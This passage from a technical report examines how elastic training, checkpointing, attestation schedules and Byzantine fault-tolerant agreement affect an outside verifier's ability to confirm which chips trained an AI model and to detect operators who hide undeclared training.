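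The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. About half of the remaining time went to reconfigurations, and the rest to rare cases in which elasticity failed. Reconfigurations therefore took about two minutes of every hour, which fits Google's statement that hardware interrupted the run several times an hour. Google's run is better evidence that elastic training works for a whole run than Meta's short test is, but Google describes in much less detail how its system decides which chips take part.

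Google also uses deterministic replay to find chips that compute wrongly. When a step produces suspicious numbers, the system immediately repeats it and compares checksums from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps for this reason, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption. The system excluded the faulty chips within minutes.

A step count can also overstate progress because it includes repeated steps. About 4.5% of the steps computed for Gemini 2.5 were replays or rollbacks that engineers made while debugging the model. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026) gives the run's goodput, its rate of effective progress, as 93%. Excluding the repeated steps would lower that to about 89%. Any record based on step numbers therefore has to distinguish first attempts from repeats.

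The same paper describes how Google substitutes spare hardware. TPUs come in cubes of 64 chips, connected by optical switches that use mirrors to redirect a link in milliseconds. The newest system, Ironwood, has 9,216 chips in 144 cubes. Four jobs of 2,048 chips each take up 128 cubes in total and leave 16 as spares, which is one ninth of the machine and the same proportion as at Reflection AI. The scheduler can combine cubes from anywhere in the machine, so a verifier could infer little about a cube's job from its location. The verifier would need a record of the switch settings or of the chips assigned to each job.

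In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers tested a looser design. Several groups of chips, called learners, train their own copies of a model without waiting for one another. A central program, the syncer, regularly collects a part of the model from each available learner, merges the versions and sends the result back. It needs only a minimum number of learners to proceed, but waits briefly for more if time allows. It gives absent learners a weight of zero in the merge.

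In most of the tests, that minimum was one learner out of eight. In a test with chips of different speeds, removing the short extra wait cut the average score on image tasks from 37.0 to 25.7, even though no learner had failed.

The team simulated failures in up to 2.4 million chips and applied them to training on roughly a thousand real chips. Each simulated chip was interrupted once a year on average, about six times as often as chips in the Llama 3 run. With 1.2 million simulated chips, eight learners achieved a simulated goodput of 88%, against 58% for a single elastic job. The models trained on the real chips scored about the same under both methods.

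Decoupled DiLoCo can also add learners temporarily when chips at other sites are free. The researchers increased the number of learners from four to as many as 16 during training. In such a system, membership would change because of spare capacity as well as failures, so a verifier that accepts new chips only for repairs would reject honest runs.

### Other systems from 2026

*PHOENIX* (2026) changes the list of participants by moving reserved spare servers into a running job when others fail. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigns the same data to several groups of chips, so that the job still obtains the gradients it needs when a server disappears. This requires two to three times as much computation. Because the update can be complete without that server, its absence is also weaker evidence that work is missing.

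Kim and colleagues avoid a change of membership when the hardware is still usable. Their system, Leto, keeps the state needed to resume training on the same hardware but outside the process that crashed. It recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpoint-based systems they tested. Network improvements can prevent the interruption itself. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Sur, 2026) describes a protocol that spreads traffic over many paths and routes around broken ones. OpenAI and Microsoft use it in their largest training clusters, where jobs now survive many network failures that would previously have stopped them.

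| System | Response to a failure | Effect on the participants | Scale of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-HSDP | Restarts one replica | 8,192 GPUs leave for about 10 minutes | 98,304 GPUs, one short run |
| Gemini 2.5 training | Continues with fewer slices | One slice leaves until it recovers | Several groups of 8,960 TPUs, a whole run |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Merges the available learners | One learner may be absent | About a thousand TPUs; 2.4 million simulated |
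| PHOENIX | Swaps in a reserved spare | One server replaces another | 512 A100s |
| SPARe | Uses redundant work | A server leaves | 600,000 GPUs, simulated |
| Leto | Resumes on the same hardware | None | 72 A100s; 131,072 GPUs simulated |

Designs like Leto and the new network protocol help a verifier most because they reduce the number of absences that need an explanation, but they do not help with hardware faults that require repair or replacement.

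### How one job can split into two

Meta's system is internal, but an open-source package offers similar functions for PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. According to PyTorch's *torchft* page, the package handles faults at each step so that an error does not interrupt the whole job. A coordinator called the lighthouse decides which replicas take part. Each replica has a manager that communicates with the lighthouse and sends it heartbeats, which are short, regular messages confirming that the replica is still running.

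PyTorch's *Coordination (Low Level API)* lists torchft's main settings. The operator chooses the minimum number of replicas for a quorum, how long the lighthouse waits for replicas to join, and how long a replica can go without sending a heartbeat before it counts as gone. Before the replicas commit a step, torchft checks that every process in a replica has succeeded, much like the two-phase check in FT-HSDP.

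PyTorch's *Assumptions and Recommendations* explains that the lighthouse can change the membership safely only if at least one replica belongs to both the old group and the new one. Waiting longer for replicas to join makes this overlap more likely. If replicas connect to different lighthouses, each lighthouse can form its own quorum and the job splits in two, a fault known as split brain. For example, if a job has 12 replicas and a minimum of six, two groups of six could both continue from the same model and produce two different ones. A minimum of seven prevents this, because 12 replicas cannot form two groups of seven. But if the operator later expands the job to 14 replicas without raising the minimum, a split becomes possible again.

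Raising the minimum makes the job more likely to stop. With a minimum of seven, the job stops when six of its 12 replicas are missing, and replicas can fail in groups. PyTorch warns that a replica crashes if its request for a quorum times out, and that a cascade of timeouts can crash a majority of replicas. It therefore recommends long timeouts, but these keep dead replicas on the list for longer, which makes the list less accurate for a verifier.

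A split job is an expensive mistake for an honest operator, but it is more serious for a verifier because each half would have a consistent log in which the other half had apparently failed. An operator could present one log and leave the second model undeclared. A minimum replica count in the software does not prevent this, since the operator chooses the setting and can run a second lighthouse. The verifier has to account for the missing half by other means, and should investigate the loss of half the replicas even if the rest continue normally.

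### Each list of participants as an epoch

A verifier who wants to know which chips trained a model can base membership epochs on the list of training participants, which changes more often than the list of chips installed in the cluster.

A cluster with one failure every 18 minutes has 80 failures a day. If each failure causes a departure and a return, the membership list changes 160 times a day, or 14,400 times in 90 days. The average epoch lasts nine minutes, or 27 steps of 20 seconds. At one failure every 50 minutes, the list would still change about 5,200 times in 90 days. If failures occur at random every 18 minutes on average, there is about a 40% chance that a second replica fails during a 10-minute repair, so the record must allow for several absences at once.

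Collecting a fresh report from every participating chip in every epoch would produce about 1.4 billion reports over the 90 days. Checking only the replicas that return would require about 59 million reports. This second approach is easier to justify because the chips in the other replicas have not changed, though they would still need periodic checks. A returning replica is out of training for about 10 minutes, so the verifier could check its chips during that time without delaying the other replicas.

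At a minimum, the record of an epoch should contain the following:

- The member list should identify each chip by its hardware key and refer to its latest attestation report. A list of replica names would not reveal that the operator had swapped chips within a replica.
- The first and last step numbers connect the list to the training run. An eight-minute epoch should contain about 24 steps. If it contains only 10, the operator should be able to point to a stall.
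- A hash of the previous record joins the records into a chain. If the operator alters an old record, its hash will no longer match the one in the record that follows.
- The reason for the change could be a memory error on a particular server, planned maintenance or newly available chips. The verifier can compare this with repair records.

Suppose that a memory error disables a server in replica 7 at step 41,200. The next record lists 11 replicas with 90,112 chips and gives the memory error as the reason. About 20 steps later replica 7 returns, and a new record again lists 98,304 chips. Replica 7 now has eight new chips, and its other 8,184 have the same identities as before. The verifier can then look for the eight missing chips in the operator's repair log, which has to show what happened to them.

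The chain of hashes protects the records only if someone outside the cluster holds a copy of the latest hash. Otherwise the operator could change an old record and recalculate every hash after it. Sending the verifier a 32-byte hash at each change would prevent this and take almost no bandwidth. If the verifier also accepts only one successor to each record, the operator cannot later substitute a different history.

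Software for shared ledgers already records membership in a similar way. Microsoft's *Consensus Protocol* page, part of the documentation for its Confidential Consortium Framework, gives an example of one server replacing another. The change takes effect only after quorums in both the old and new configurations have acknowledged it. A separate ledger entry then marks the old server as retired. An epoch record could use the same two stages, so that a chip's departure would need its own entry rather than being inferred from its absence on the next list.

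### Why the training log is not yet evidence

Existing logs contain part of this information. A torchft quorum record has an ID number, a creation time and a list of participants, with each participant's name, network addresses and current step. PyTorch's documentation lists no field for a signature, a reason for the change or a hash of the previous record. An optional data field could hold a reference to an attestation report, but each participant's name is a text label, and nothing in the record ties it to a particular chip.

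The larger problem is that the operator can alter the lighthouse, the replicas and the stored log. Signing the log would not help if the operator held the signing key. An independent party, or hardware that the operator cannot alter, would have to confirm the entries during the run.

These systems also assume that members may fail but do not lie. PyTorch compares the lighthouse to Raft, a common protocol for keeping several servers in agreement. Raft tolerates servers that stop, but not Byzantine faults, in which a member lies. FT-HSDP makes the same assumption when it treats the highest reported step number as correct. As Salpekar and colleagues describe the protocol, if one replica reported too high a number, all the others would appear to be behind and would try to copy its model. Trusting these reports is reasonable inside one company, where every replica runs the same software for the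 same owner, but it gives an outsider no reason to believe the resulting list of members.

Timeouts cause a further difficulty, because FT-HSDP treats a replica as failed after 60 seconds without a response, whatever the cause. Meta has a separate tool that could help an honest operator fill in the reason. It collects data from all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds and works out which ones the rest are waiting for. In tests with about 1,500 deliberate failures, on jobs of hundreds of GPUs, it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the search to a small group in the others. At 80 failures a day, that accuracy would leave about two a day not traced to a single server. The tool holds its data only temporarily in the servers' memory, so an operator would have to save the data to show them to a verifier.

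Decoupled DiLoCo provides the most detailed log, an event tape that records every failure and recovery, how much data each learner has processed, and the order in which the learners and the syncer exchanged messages. Rerunning the training from the tape produces a bit-for-bit identical model. A verifier could use the tape to rerun the training between two checkpoints, and a match would be strong evidence that the recorded sequence of updates produced the model.

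A replay would not show that the recorded failures were real. The same researchers used a simulator to write tapes of invented failures, then trained real models from them. A replay also gives the same result on different hardware of a suitable type, so it cannot identify the chips that did the original work. Identifying them would require the chips in each learner to sign their entries with their own hardware keys during the original run, and the verifier to receive those signatures before the operator had time to construct an alternative tape.

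## Mathematical models of checkpoints, restarts and the time between attestations

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work that a run has to repeat after a failure, but it takes time away from training. A standard formula gives the checkpoint interval that best balances the two. A verifier faces a similar tradeoff in deciding how often to check each chip, but the formula does not apply directly, because a dishonest operator can choose when to cheat, whereas hardware fails at random.

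### The best interval between checkpoints

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* derives the formula from two costs. Let c be the training time lost in saving one checkpoint, t the time between checkpoints, g the number of GPUs and λ the failure rate of a single GPU. Saving takes up a share c/t of the run. Failures occur at a rate of gλ, and each one wipes out half an interval of work on average, because it is equally likely to come at any point between two checkpoints. The total share of time lost is

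L(t) = c/t + gλt/2

A longer interval shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Setting the derivative, −c/t² + gλ/2, to zero gives the minimum:

t = √(2c/(gλ))

At this interval the two overheads are equal. Young published an equivalent formula in 1974. According to *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), the formula is a good first approximation for any pattern of random failures, even if errors are detected only after a delay.

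Epoch AI applies the formula to Llama 3. The model has 405 billion parameters, and a checkpoint holds three four-byte numbers for each, or 4,860 GB in total. Meta's storage accepts about 2,000 GB per second, so a save takes 2.43 seconds. With 16,384 GPUs and one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a failure occurs about every three hours. The best interval between checkpoints is then 231 seconds, and the run loses 2.1% of its time, half to saving and half to repeated work. The interval and the loss are calculated and may differ from Meta's actual figures.

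The 2.1% also leaves out the time to load a checkpoint after a failure, which Epoch AI puts at about five minutes. At one failure every three hours, loading would take another 2.8% of the time, more than the other two losses combined. Loading time hardly affects the best interval between checkpoints, because the run loads one once per failure however often it saves. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) sets out a later version of the formula, by Daly, that includes recovery time. Using it would lengthen the interval here by only about 1%.

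Lablup saved checkpoints much less often than the formula's optimum. For most of its run, a save took about 18 seconds and the job ended abnormally every 56 hours, which gives a best interval of 45 minutes, but the actual interval was 134 minutes. The calculated loss of time was still only 2.2%, compared with 1.3% at the best interval, because the curve is flat near its minimum. A verifier can therefore infer almost nothing from an unusual interval, but could ask for more frequent checkpoints with little added burden. The 23 abnormal endings each wasted 0.98 hours of training on average, close to the half-interval that the model predicts. Loading data then took another 33 minutes per restart.

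The approximation fails when several failures are likely within one interval, since the run may then have to repeat the same stretch of work more than once. In Epoch AI's exact model, the expected time to complete an interval is

(e^(gλt) − 1)/(gλ) + c

The square-root formula gives nearly the best interval between saves as long as a save takes much less time than the average gap between failures. With Llama 3's model and storage, a save would take as long as that gap at about 70 million GPUs.

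### Storage and copies in memory

Salpekar and colleagues' system writes the model to remote storage every 100 steps, or every 33 minutes at about 20 seconds a step. They expect a failure every 18 minutes on average, so only 16% of the intervals between saves would pass without one. If every failure sent the whole run back to storage, the exact model gives 2.9 hours of elapsed time per hour of progress, not counting restart time. The simple formula gives 1.9 hours. Their estimate of 44% effective training time with full restarts omits repeated work, so it is too high unless the operator saves far more often.

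The long interval makes sense because returning replicas copy the model from healthy ones, so the system needs the stored copy only to reboot everything. The system also writes a small file at every step with each GPU's position in the training data, so that a replica can resume without skipping or repeating data.

Epoch AI considers a related design in which each GPU regularly copies its part of the checkpoint to the memory of four others. For Llama 3 this would take 0.32 seconds, about an eighth of the time needed to save to storage. The run would lose its state only if every GPU holding a given part failed within the same step. With two copies, 1,000 GPUs, a 60-day run, ten-second steps and one failure per server every 8,000 hours, Epoch AI's formula gives one such loss in 32,000 runs. (The article gives one in 533, which is 60 times too frequent for the inputs it lists.) But the formula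 assumes that failures are independent. The power events that disabled Reflection AI's entire fleet would have erased every copy in memory, so operators still need to save checkpoints to storage.

Recovery from memory is also faster. *TierCheck* (2026) reports that models with 20 billion parameters loaded in about 5 seconds from a server's own memory, just under 10 from another server's, and 18 to 20 after the loss of a rack, when the system had to use a third tier.

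Copies in memory soon disappear, which is a drawback for a verifier. At one failure every 18 minutes, Meta's system would lose and regain a replica nearly twice between stored checkpoints. A stored file can serve as evidence months later, but there is no record of the state a returning replica loaded unless the software records its hash at the time.

### What a restart does to the evidence

A restart interrupts both a chip's work and the evidence about it. The GPUs set up new connections, with new session keys if they encrypt their traffic, and any count held in ordinary memory returns to zero. *FFTrainer* (2025) describes the usual order, in which the software rebuilds the network connections before each process loads its part of the checkpoint. The verifier could require fresh attestation reports between these steps, before a new member receives any of the model.

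Some devices can sign a statement about their own restarts. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many servers, can sign its current clock together with counts of resets and restarts, according to Arch Linux's *tpm2_gettime(1)*. IETF's *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, a standard format for attestation evidence, has fields for the time since the last boot, the number of boots and a value that distinguishes one boot from the next. If a server reports 50 hours of uptime at 9:00 on Monday and three hours at 9:00 on Tuesday, it last restarted at 6:00 on Tuesday. If its boot count rose by four between the two reports, it also restarted three other times. The verifier still can't determine from these fields what the server ran in the 21 hours between the first report and the last restart. According to the standard, a token's timestamp may also be days newer than some of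 the data inside it, such as measurements taken at boot.

A count of work done has to survive a loss of power, or the operator could erase it by unplugging the chip. O'Gara and colleagues propose monotonic counters, which can only rise, in memory that keeps its contents without power. The chip could write every increase to that memory, or write less often and round the value up at each boot. Rounding up prevents an operator from hiding work by cutting the power, but it overcounts the work of a chip that restarts often, even if the operator is honest. Writing every increase is difficult because existing hardware counters tend to be slow and wear out, as *CRISP* (2024) notes. Advancing a counter once per checkpoint would be more practical than once per operation.

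Replacing a chip adds a complication because the new chip's counter starts at zero. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) solves this problem for programs that move between machines. The new machine adds the old counter's value to its own, and the program stops if the old value does not load correctly. A cluster could do the same for each position in a replica, so that replacing a chip would not reset the record of work done there.

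An operator might also load an old checkpoint and present it as the latest one, which erases the work in between from the record. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes the usual defence, which is to save a counter value with the state and compare it with a protected counter on recovery; if the values differ, the state is old.

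*Rollbaccine* (2025) distinguishes systems that detect such a rollback and refuse to run on old data from systems that also recover the newer data and continue. Neither response suits AI training, because engineers sometimes return to an old checkpoint on purpose, as Google's engineers did while debugging Gemini 2.5. A verifier needs a record of the rollback but has no reason to prevent it. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) argues for auditable rollback in cloud applications for similar reasons.

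A monotonic counter does not stop an operator from running two copies of a program at once, according to *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026), a study of programs in Intel's protected environments. The study finds that a full defence requires a trusted third party or a group of machines that fills that role. Training runs are easy to copy. At 50 GB per second, a checkpoint the size of Llama 3's would reach a second cluster in under two minutes, and both clusters could then continue training from it.

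### Linking each checkpoint to the last

The chain of epoch records from the previous section can cover checkpoints too. At each save, the operator computes a hash of the following items and sends it to the verifier:

- the hash of the new checkpoint
- the hash of the current member list
- the hash of the previous record
- the hash of the checkpoint from which training last resumed

The last two items are separate because a run's history can branch even if its log does not. Suppose that engineers save checkpoint 43, notice a problem and return to checkpoint 40. The next record follows the one for checkpoint 43 but lists checkpoint 40 as its starting point. The verifier then knows that the operator abandoned three intervals of work, and can still count the computation spent on them. An honest operator may also start several attempts from the same checkpoint. One of Lablup's jobs failed 30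 times in a row after 25 hours of successful training. Those retries would have broken a rule that allowed each checkpoint only one continuation, but not a rule that allows each log record only one successor.

Checkpoints take much more storage than their hashes. At one save every 231 seconds, Llama 3's 54 days of training would have produced about 20,000 checkpoints totalling 98 million GB. An operator could keep every hash but only a few of the full checkpoints. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes hash trees, which combine hashes in pairs until only one remains, so that someone can check part of a training run without the rest. If 16,384 GPUs each hashed their own part of a checkpoint, 14 further hashes, or 448 bytes, would be enough to prove that one part belonged to that checkpoint.

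This chain prevents the operator from rewriting the member list for an old checkpoint, inserting a checkpoint later or concealing a rollback within the declared run. But a hash only fixes what the operator claimed at the time. It cannot be used to verify that the listed chips produced the checkpoint or to detect further training on a copy elsewhere. A copy might also return to the declared cluster after undeclared training, so some proposals delay the import of old checkpoints (a later section calculates the effect).

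### Two runs presented as one

An operator could also join the records of two runs into a false history. It might report the first half of a harmless run A, then switch to the checkpoints of run B, which used undisclosed training data. A restart is a convenient place to make the switch, because the verifier already expects an interruption there.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested ways to detect this. In their scheme, the operator gives the verifier its data, code, settings and checkpoints. They simulated a join by training two copies of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, and switching from one to the other after the ninth checkpoint. Two signs gave the join away:

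- The parameters changed far more between the last checkpoint of run A and the first of run B than between neighbouring checkpoints of a single run.
- Models temporarily memorise their recent training data and then gradually forget it. After the join, the model showed no trace of having memorised the data reported for earlier segments.

An operator could hide the large jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints that move from A to B in small steps. These checkpoints failed the memorisation test, even when the researchers tested only 1% of the data, because they had not been trained on the data reported for them.

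The most reliable check is to retrain a segment from one checkpoint and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Small differences are normal, so the verifier divides the error by the distance that the parameters moved during the segment and sets a tolerance for that ratio. Retraining every segment would take too much compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that random sampling is likely to miss a single join. In a run with 1,000 segments, retraining ten at random would have a 1% chance of including the segment containing the join. It is better to apply the tests that take little compute to every segment and retrain the suspicious ones. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests, without retraining, would take 1.3% of the original training compute.

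Another proposal is to derive the model's starting weights and the order of its training data from a hash of the dataset. Any change to the data would then change the order completely, making it much harder to invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

Elastic training weakens this defence. In Meta's system, a replica that drops out trains on its remaining data later than planned, so the actual order depends on which replicas failed and when. The verifier could use the file of data positions to explain the difference, but would have to trust the recorded failures, which an operator could invent to justify a convenient order.

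The tests can also miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and an operator might shrink a suspicious jump by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while. Reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training, generates its data during training, so nobody can fix the order in advance. The memorisation effect grew stronger in larger models, up to one billion parameters, but weaker near the end of training. Current models are hundreds of times larger, so the tests are a promising way to select segments for closer inspection but do not yet prove an unbroken history.

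### Measuring on a schedule and reporting later

Attestation has a similar trade-off to checkpointing. Frequent checks take time and bandwidth, while long intervals allow more undeclared work. A random failure destroys half a checkpoint interval of training on average, but an operator who knows when the next attestation is due can use almost the whole interval for undeclared work.

*ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) replaces the single interval between attestations with two, T_M between measurements and T_C between collections. The method is for small embedded devices that malware might infect. Each device measures its own software on a schedule, rather than on request, and stores the results for the verifier to collect later. Each record contains the time, a hash of the device's memory and an authentication code computed with a secret key. Malware can delete or alter the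 records but cannot forge them, so the verifier detects any tampering at the next collection.

T_M determines how long an infection can last without being measured, and T_C determines how long its detection may be delayed. Suppose a GPU measured itself every 10 minutes (T_M) and the verifier collected the results once a day (T_C). The GPU would have to store 144 records. A change that lasted less than 10 minutes could go unmeasured, and the verifier might not detect a longer one until a day later. Collection takes little time. On a 1 GHz test board, reading and sending a stored result took 0.015 milliseconds, while measuring 10 MB of memory took 286 milliseconds.

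This would help with network faults, which are routine in a large cluster. A GPU that lost its connection for six hours could keep measuring itself and deliver the missing records afterwards, leaving no attestation gap, though a GPU that lost power would still have one.

ERASMUS needs a clock that software cannot reset. Otherwise malware could delete a measurement that reveals it, turn the clock back and let the device take a clean measurement for the same time. ERASMUS rules out software changes to the clock but not physical ones. That is reasonable when the threat is malware, but a cluster's operator has physical access to every chip. Current NVIDIA GPUs attest in reply to a nonce, so they would need new firmware to take measurements on a schedule.

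A device with urgent work may need to abort a measurement, but malware could also abort one to avoid detection, so the method has its own version of the absence problem. Carpent and colleagues suggest letting the device postpone the measurement within a fixed window, but concede that the verifier needs outside information or a policy to judge whether the interruption was justified.

### Evidence that firmware stayed in place

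An operator could run other firmware between checks and restore the approved version before the next one. Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that the required firmware stayed present:

- **A counter that only rises.** The chip would add one for every clock cycle it runs without properly signed firmware. An unchanged value at the next check means that no such cycle occurred. The counter must be too large to wrap around: at two billion cycles per second, a 32-bit counter would return to its old value after about two seconds, but a 64-bit one would take almost 300 years.
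- **Secure boot that nobody can turn off.** A firmware update could remove the option to start the chip with unapproved firmware. Manufacturers have tried this before, and attackers found ways around it.
- **A password held in memory.** The verifier sends the chip an encrypted password at boot and asks for it back later. If the chip has lost power, the password is gone.
- **Randomly timed queries.** The chip has to answer quickly, so that the operator has no time to restore the approved firmware. This may be impossible if the cluster has no connection to the outside.
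- **External meters.** Electricity readings can show that a chip ran continuously, though not which firmware it ran.

The counter best suits a cluster with many repairs, because switching a chip off and on again does not change it. The password is lost whenever a chip loses power, even for a legitimate reason, so the verifier has to issue a new one and decide whether to believe the explanation for the outage. This may be manageable if it happens rarely. At the reset rate of the model-serving cluster described earlier, 100,000 GPUs would have fewer than three resets a day. Maintenance would add many more, since Meta updated a few servers at a time, about once a day, while training Llama 3.

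### The chance of missing a gap

The value of random queries is easy to calculate. If checks come at random and independently of one another, at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that none falls within a gap of d hours is

P(missed) = e^(−rd)

| Length of gap | One check per 6 hours | One check per hour | One check per 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 97% | 85% | 37% |
| 1 hour | 85% | 37% | 0.2% |
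| 6 hours | 37% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| 24 hours | 2% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

To have a 95% chance of noticing a gap, the verifier needs to make an average of three checks during the gap. Hourly checks therefore reach that probability only for gaps of three hours or more. Checking 100,000 chips hourly would generate about 28 reports per second.

Dividing one long absence into several short ones does not help the operator, because only the total time matters. Six 10-minute absences have the same 37% chance of escaping hourly checks as a single one-hour absence. Using more chips at once makes detection more likely if the verifier checks each chip independently. The probability that all eight GPUs of a server would escape notice for an hour is e^(−8), or 0.03%.

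Fixed hourly checks would catch every gap longer than an hour, but an operator who knew the schedule could exploit every shorter one. Checking at one random moment within each hour only partly fixes this, because after a check at 10:05 the operator knows that the next won't come before 11:00. The irregular schedule that Carpent and colleagues suggest has the same weakness if it sets a minimum time between measurements and the operator can tell when one has taken place. With fully random checks, knowing when the last one happened doesn't help the operator predict the next. However, some chips will go unchecked for hours by chance, so a verifier might combine random checks with a maximum interval.

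Frequent random checks narrow down when a chip disappeared, which makes it easier to compare the absence with repair logs and power readings. The checks do not directly show the verifier whether the chip crashed or was diverted. A later section applies similar calculations to random samples of chips and of their memory.

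## Theorems about agreement among faulty and changing members

Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have worked out how a group of computers can agree when some of them fail or send false information. Such a group may have to agree on who its members are, so chips might be able to vote on which chips belong to their cluster. But the theorems assume a limit on how many members are faulty at once, and a cluster's operator can exceed any such limit.

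### How many members must agree

A member with a crash fault stops and stays silent, while one with a Byzantine fault can do anything, including sending different messages to different members. The group size needed to tolerate each kind of fault depends on how much any two quorums must overlap.

Suppose a group has n members, up to f of which may be faulty. The group must be able to act on n − f replies, because the other f may never arrive. Any two sets of n − f members have at least n − 2f members in common.

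If members can only crash, two decisions need just one member in common, because that member can report the earlier decision before the group makes a conflicting one. The overlap, n − 2f, must therefore be at least 1, so the smallest group is 2f + 1. If members can lie, the shared members might all be liars who support both decisions. The overlap must then be larger than f, so n − 2f > f and the smallest group is 3f + 1. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) reaches the same bound with a different argument. The f members that did not reply may be honest but slow, so f of those that did reply may be liars, and the honest replies must outnumber theirs.

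With f = 1, three members can tolerate a crash but not a liar. Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* illustrates this with a commander who orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether the commander sent two different orders or lieutenant 2 is lying. With a third lieutenant, each lieutenant compares three reports and follows the majority, which outvotes a single lying lieutenant. If the commander is the liar, the lieutenants all have the same three reports, so they make the same choice.

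If each of the 12 replicas in Meta's elastic training test counted as one member, the group could tolerate five crashes with a quorum of seven. It could tolerate only three members that send false messages, with a quorum of eight or nine. Any two quorums of eight share at least four members, so at least one shared member is correct. The quorum can't exceed nine because the three faulty members might not reply. Designers often set the quorum at 2f + 1, where f is the number of faulty members tolerated, but that formula is for groups of exactly 3f + 1. For 12 members it gives seven, and two quorums of seven might share only two members, both faulty.

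*Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) describes how agreement fails when too many members lie. In its example, two of four members lie, and the two honest ones temporarily cannot reach each other. The liars agree on one request with the first honest member and on a different request with the second, so each request gets the three votes it needs. In a cluster, this could produce two different membership lists, each with three valid signatures.

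Signatures alone don't remove the problem. Lamport and colleagues proved that with unforgeable signed messages, honest generals can agree despite any number of traitors, but only if a general can detect a missing message. Members in Castro and Liskov's protocol also sign their messages, but the protocol still needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, because the network can delay a message for an unknown time.

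### Hardware that prevents contradictory statements

The gap between the two bounds comes from faulty members' ability to make conflicting statements to different participants, which Levin, Douceur and colleagues call equivocation in *TrInc*. Chun and colleagues prevent this by giving each member a small trusted log that the member can extend but not change. Once a member has entered its vote in a slot of the log, it can never show a different vote for that slot. Two quorums then need only one member in common, and that member can be faulty, because it cannot sign both decisions. This reduces the smallest possible group to 2f + 1 members again.

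Levin and colleagues reduce the log to a counter and a key. If each chip had this module, it could sign membership lists as follows:

1. Software outside the module submits the hash of list 418 and asks the module to advance its counter from 417 to 418.
2. The module checks that the new value is not lower than the current one.
3. It signs a statement containing its identity, the counter's identity, the old and new values and the hash, and then advances the counter.
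4. If someone later submits another list for 418, the signed statement will give 418 as both the old and the new value. Anyone who reads it can see that it only reports the counter's position and does not enter a new list.

An operator also cannot delete the counter and create a new one with the same identity, because the module numbers its counters with a master counter that never decreases.

Veronese, Correia and colleagues, in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, also use a counter that cannot skip values, and argue that no simpler trusted service would be enough. Existing Trusted Platform Modules can provide this counter. The speed penalty for trusted modules is small. In Chun and colleagues' tests, a file service protected by a software version of the log was about 4% slower than one using Castro and Liskov's protocol. Yandamuri, Abraham and colleagues, in *Communication-Efficient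 BFT Protocols Using Small Trusted Hardware to Tolerate Minority Corruption*, note that such designs typically require extra communication, which their own protocols avoid.

| Type of fault | Smallest group for f faults | With f = 1 | Faults that 12 members tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 2f + 1 | 3 members, quorum of 2 | 5, with a quorum of 7 |
| Lies | 3f + 1 | 4 members, quorum of 3 | 3, with a quorum of 8 or 9 |
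| Lies, with trusted counters | 2f + 1 | 3 members, quorum of 2 | 5, with a quorum of 7 |

Chun and colleagues also describe a version that may suit a verifier better. It keeps working with up to a third of its members faulty. With between one and two thirds faulty, it may stop, but it never gives two clients conflicting answers. In a group of 12, that guarantee against conflicting answers holds with up to six faulty members. A verifier can usually wait for a membership list, but two valid lists for the same epoch would defeat the purpose of having one.

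A trusted counter forces a chip to send every member the same message, but the chip could still sign a false reason for a departure. The counter also has to withstand tampering. Chun and colleagues considered physical attacks on tamper-resistant hardware too expensive to be realistic in most situations. Veronese and colleagues are more cautious and identify physical access as the one setting where relying on such a module is a disadvantage. Their view fits a GPU cluster better because the operator has plenty of broken chips to practise tampering on.

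### Why a silent member may only be slow

All these protocols have to decide how long to wait for a reply. In an asynchronous network, which has no upper limit on delays, no waiting time is long enough to prove that a member has stopped. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved in 1985 that in such a network no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one member might crash. Their proof allows no lies and no lost messages, and it has three steps:

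1. Some starting position leaves the outcome open. Imagine changing the members' initial votes one at a time, from all 0 to all 1. If every starting position had a fixed outcome, the outcome would have to flip somewhere because of one member's vote. But that member might be dead, and the others would then see the same thing in both cases and reach the same decision.
2. From an open position, the network can always deliver any chosen message, perhaps after some others, and leave the outcome open. Otherwise everything would depend on a single step by one member. The others must be able to decide without that member, in case it has crashed, yet its delayed step could still tip the result either way.
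3. The network can repeat this forever. Every member keeps working and every message eventually arrives, but the group never decides.

The theorem describes a sequence of delays that is possible but not necessarily likely, and Fischer and colleagues stress that it does not make agreement impossible in practice. They also give a protocol that always succeeds if a majority of members are working at the start and none fails while it runs. In this sense, agreeing on which chips work before training is easier than agreeing on which have left during it.

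The theorem doesn't apply to a lone verifier, because it has no other verifier to agree with. It can set a deadline and record every chip that misses it as absent. It will sometimes mistake a slow chip for an absent one, and no improvement in the protocol can prevent that.

Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, show how a group can live with such mistakes. Each member has a failure detector, a component that keeps a list of members it suspects of having crashed. The detector may add healthy members and remove them again later. With a majority of healthy members, two conditions are enough for agreement:

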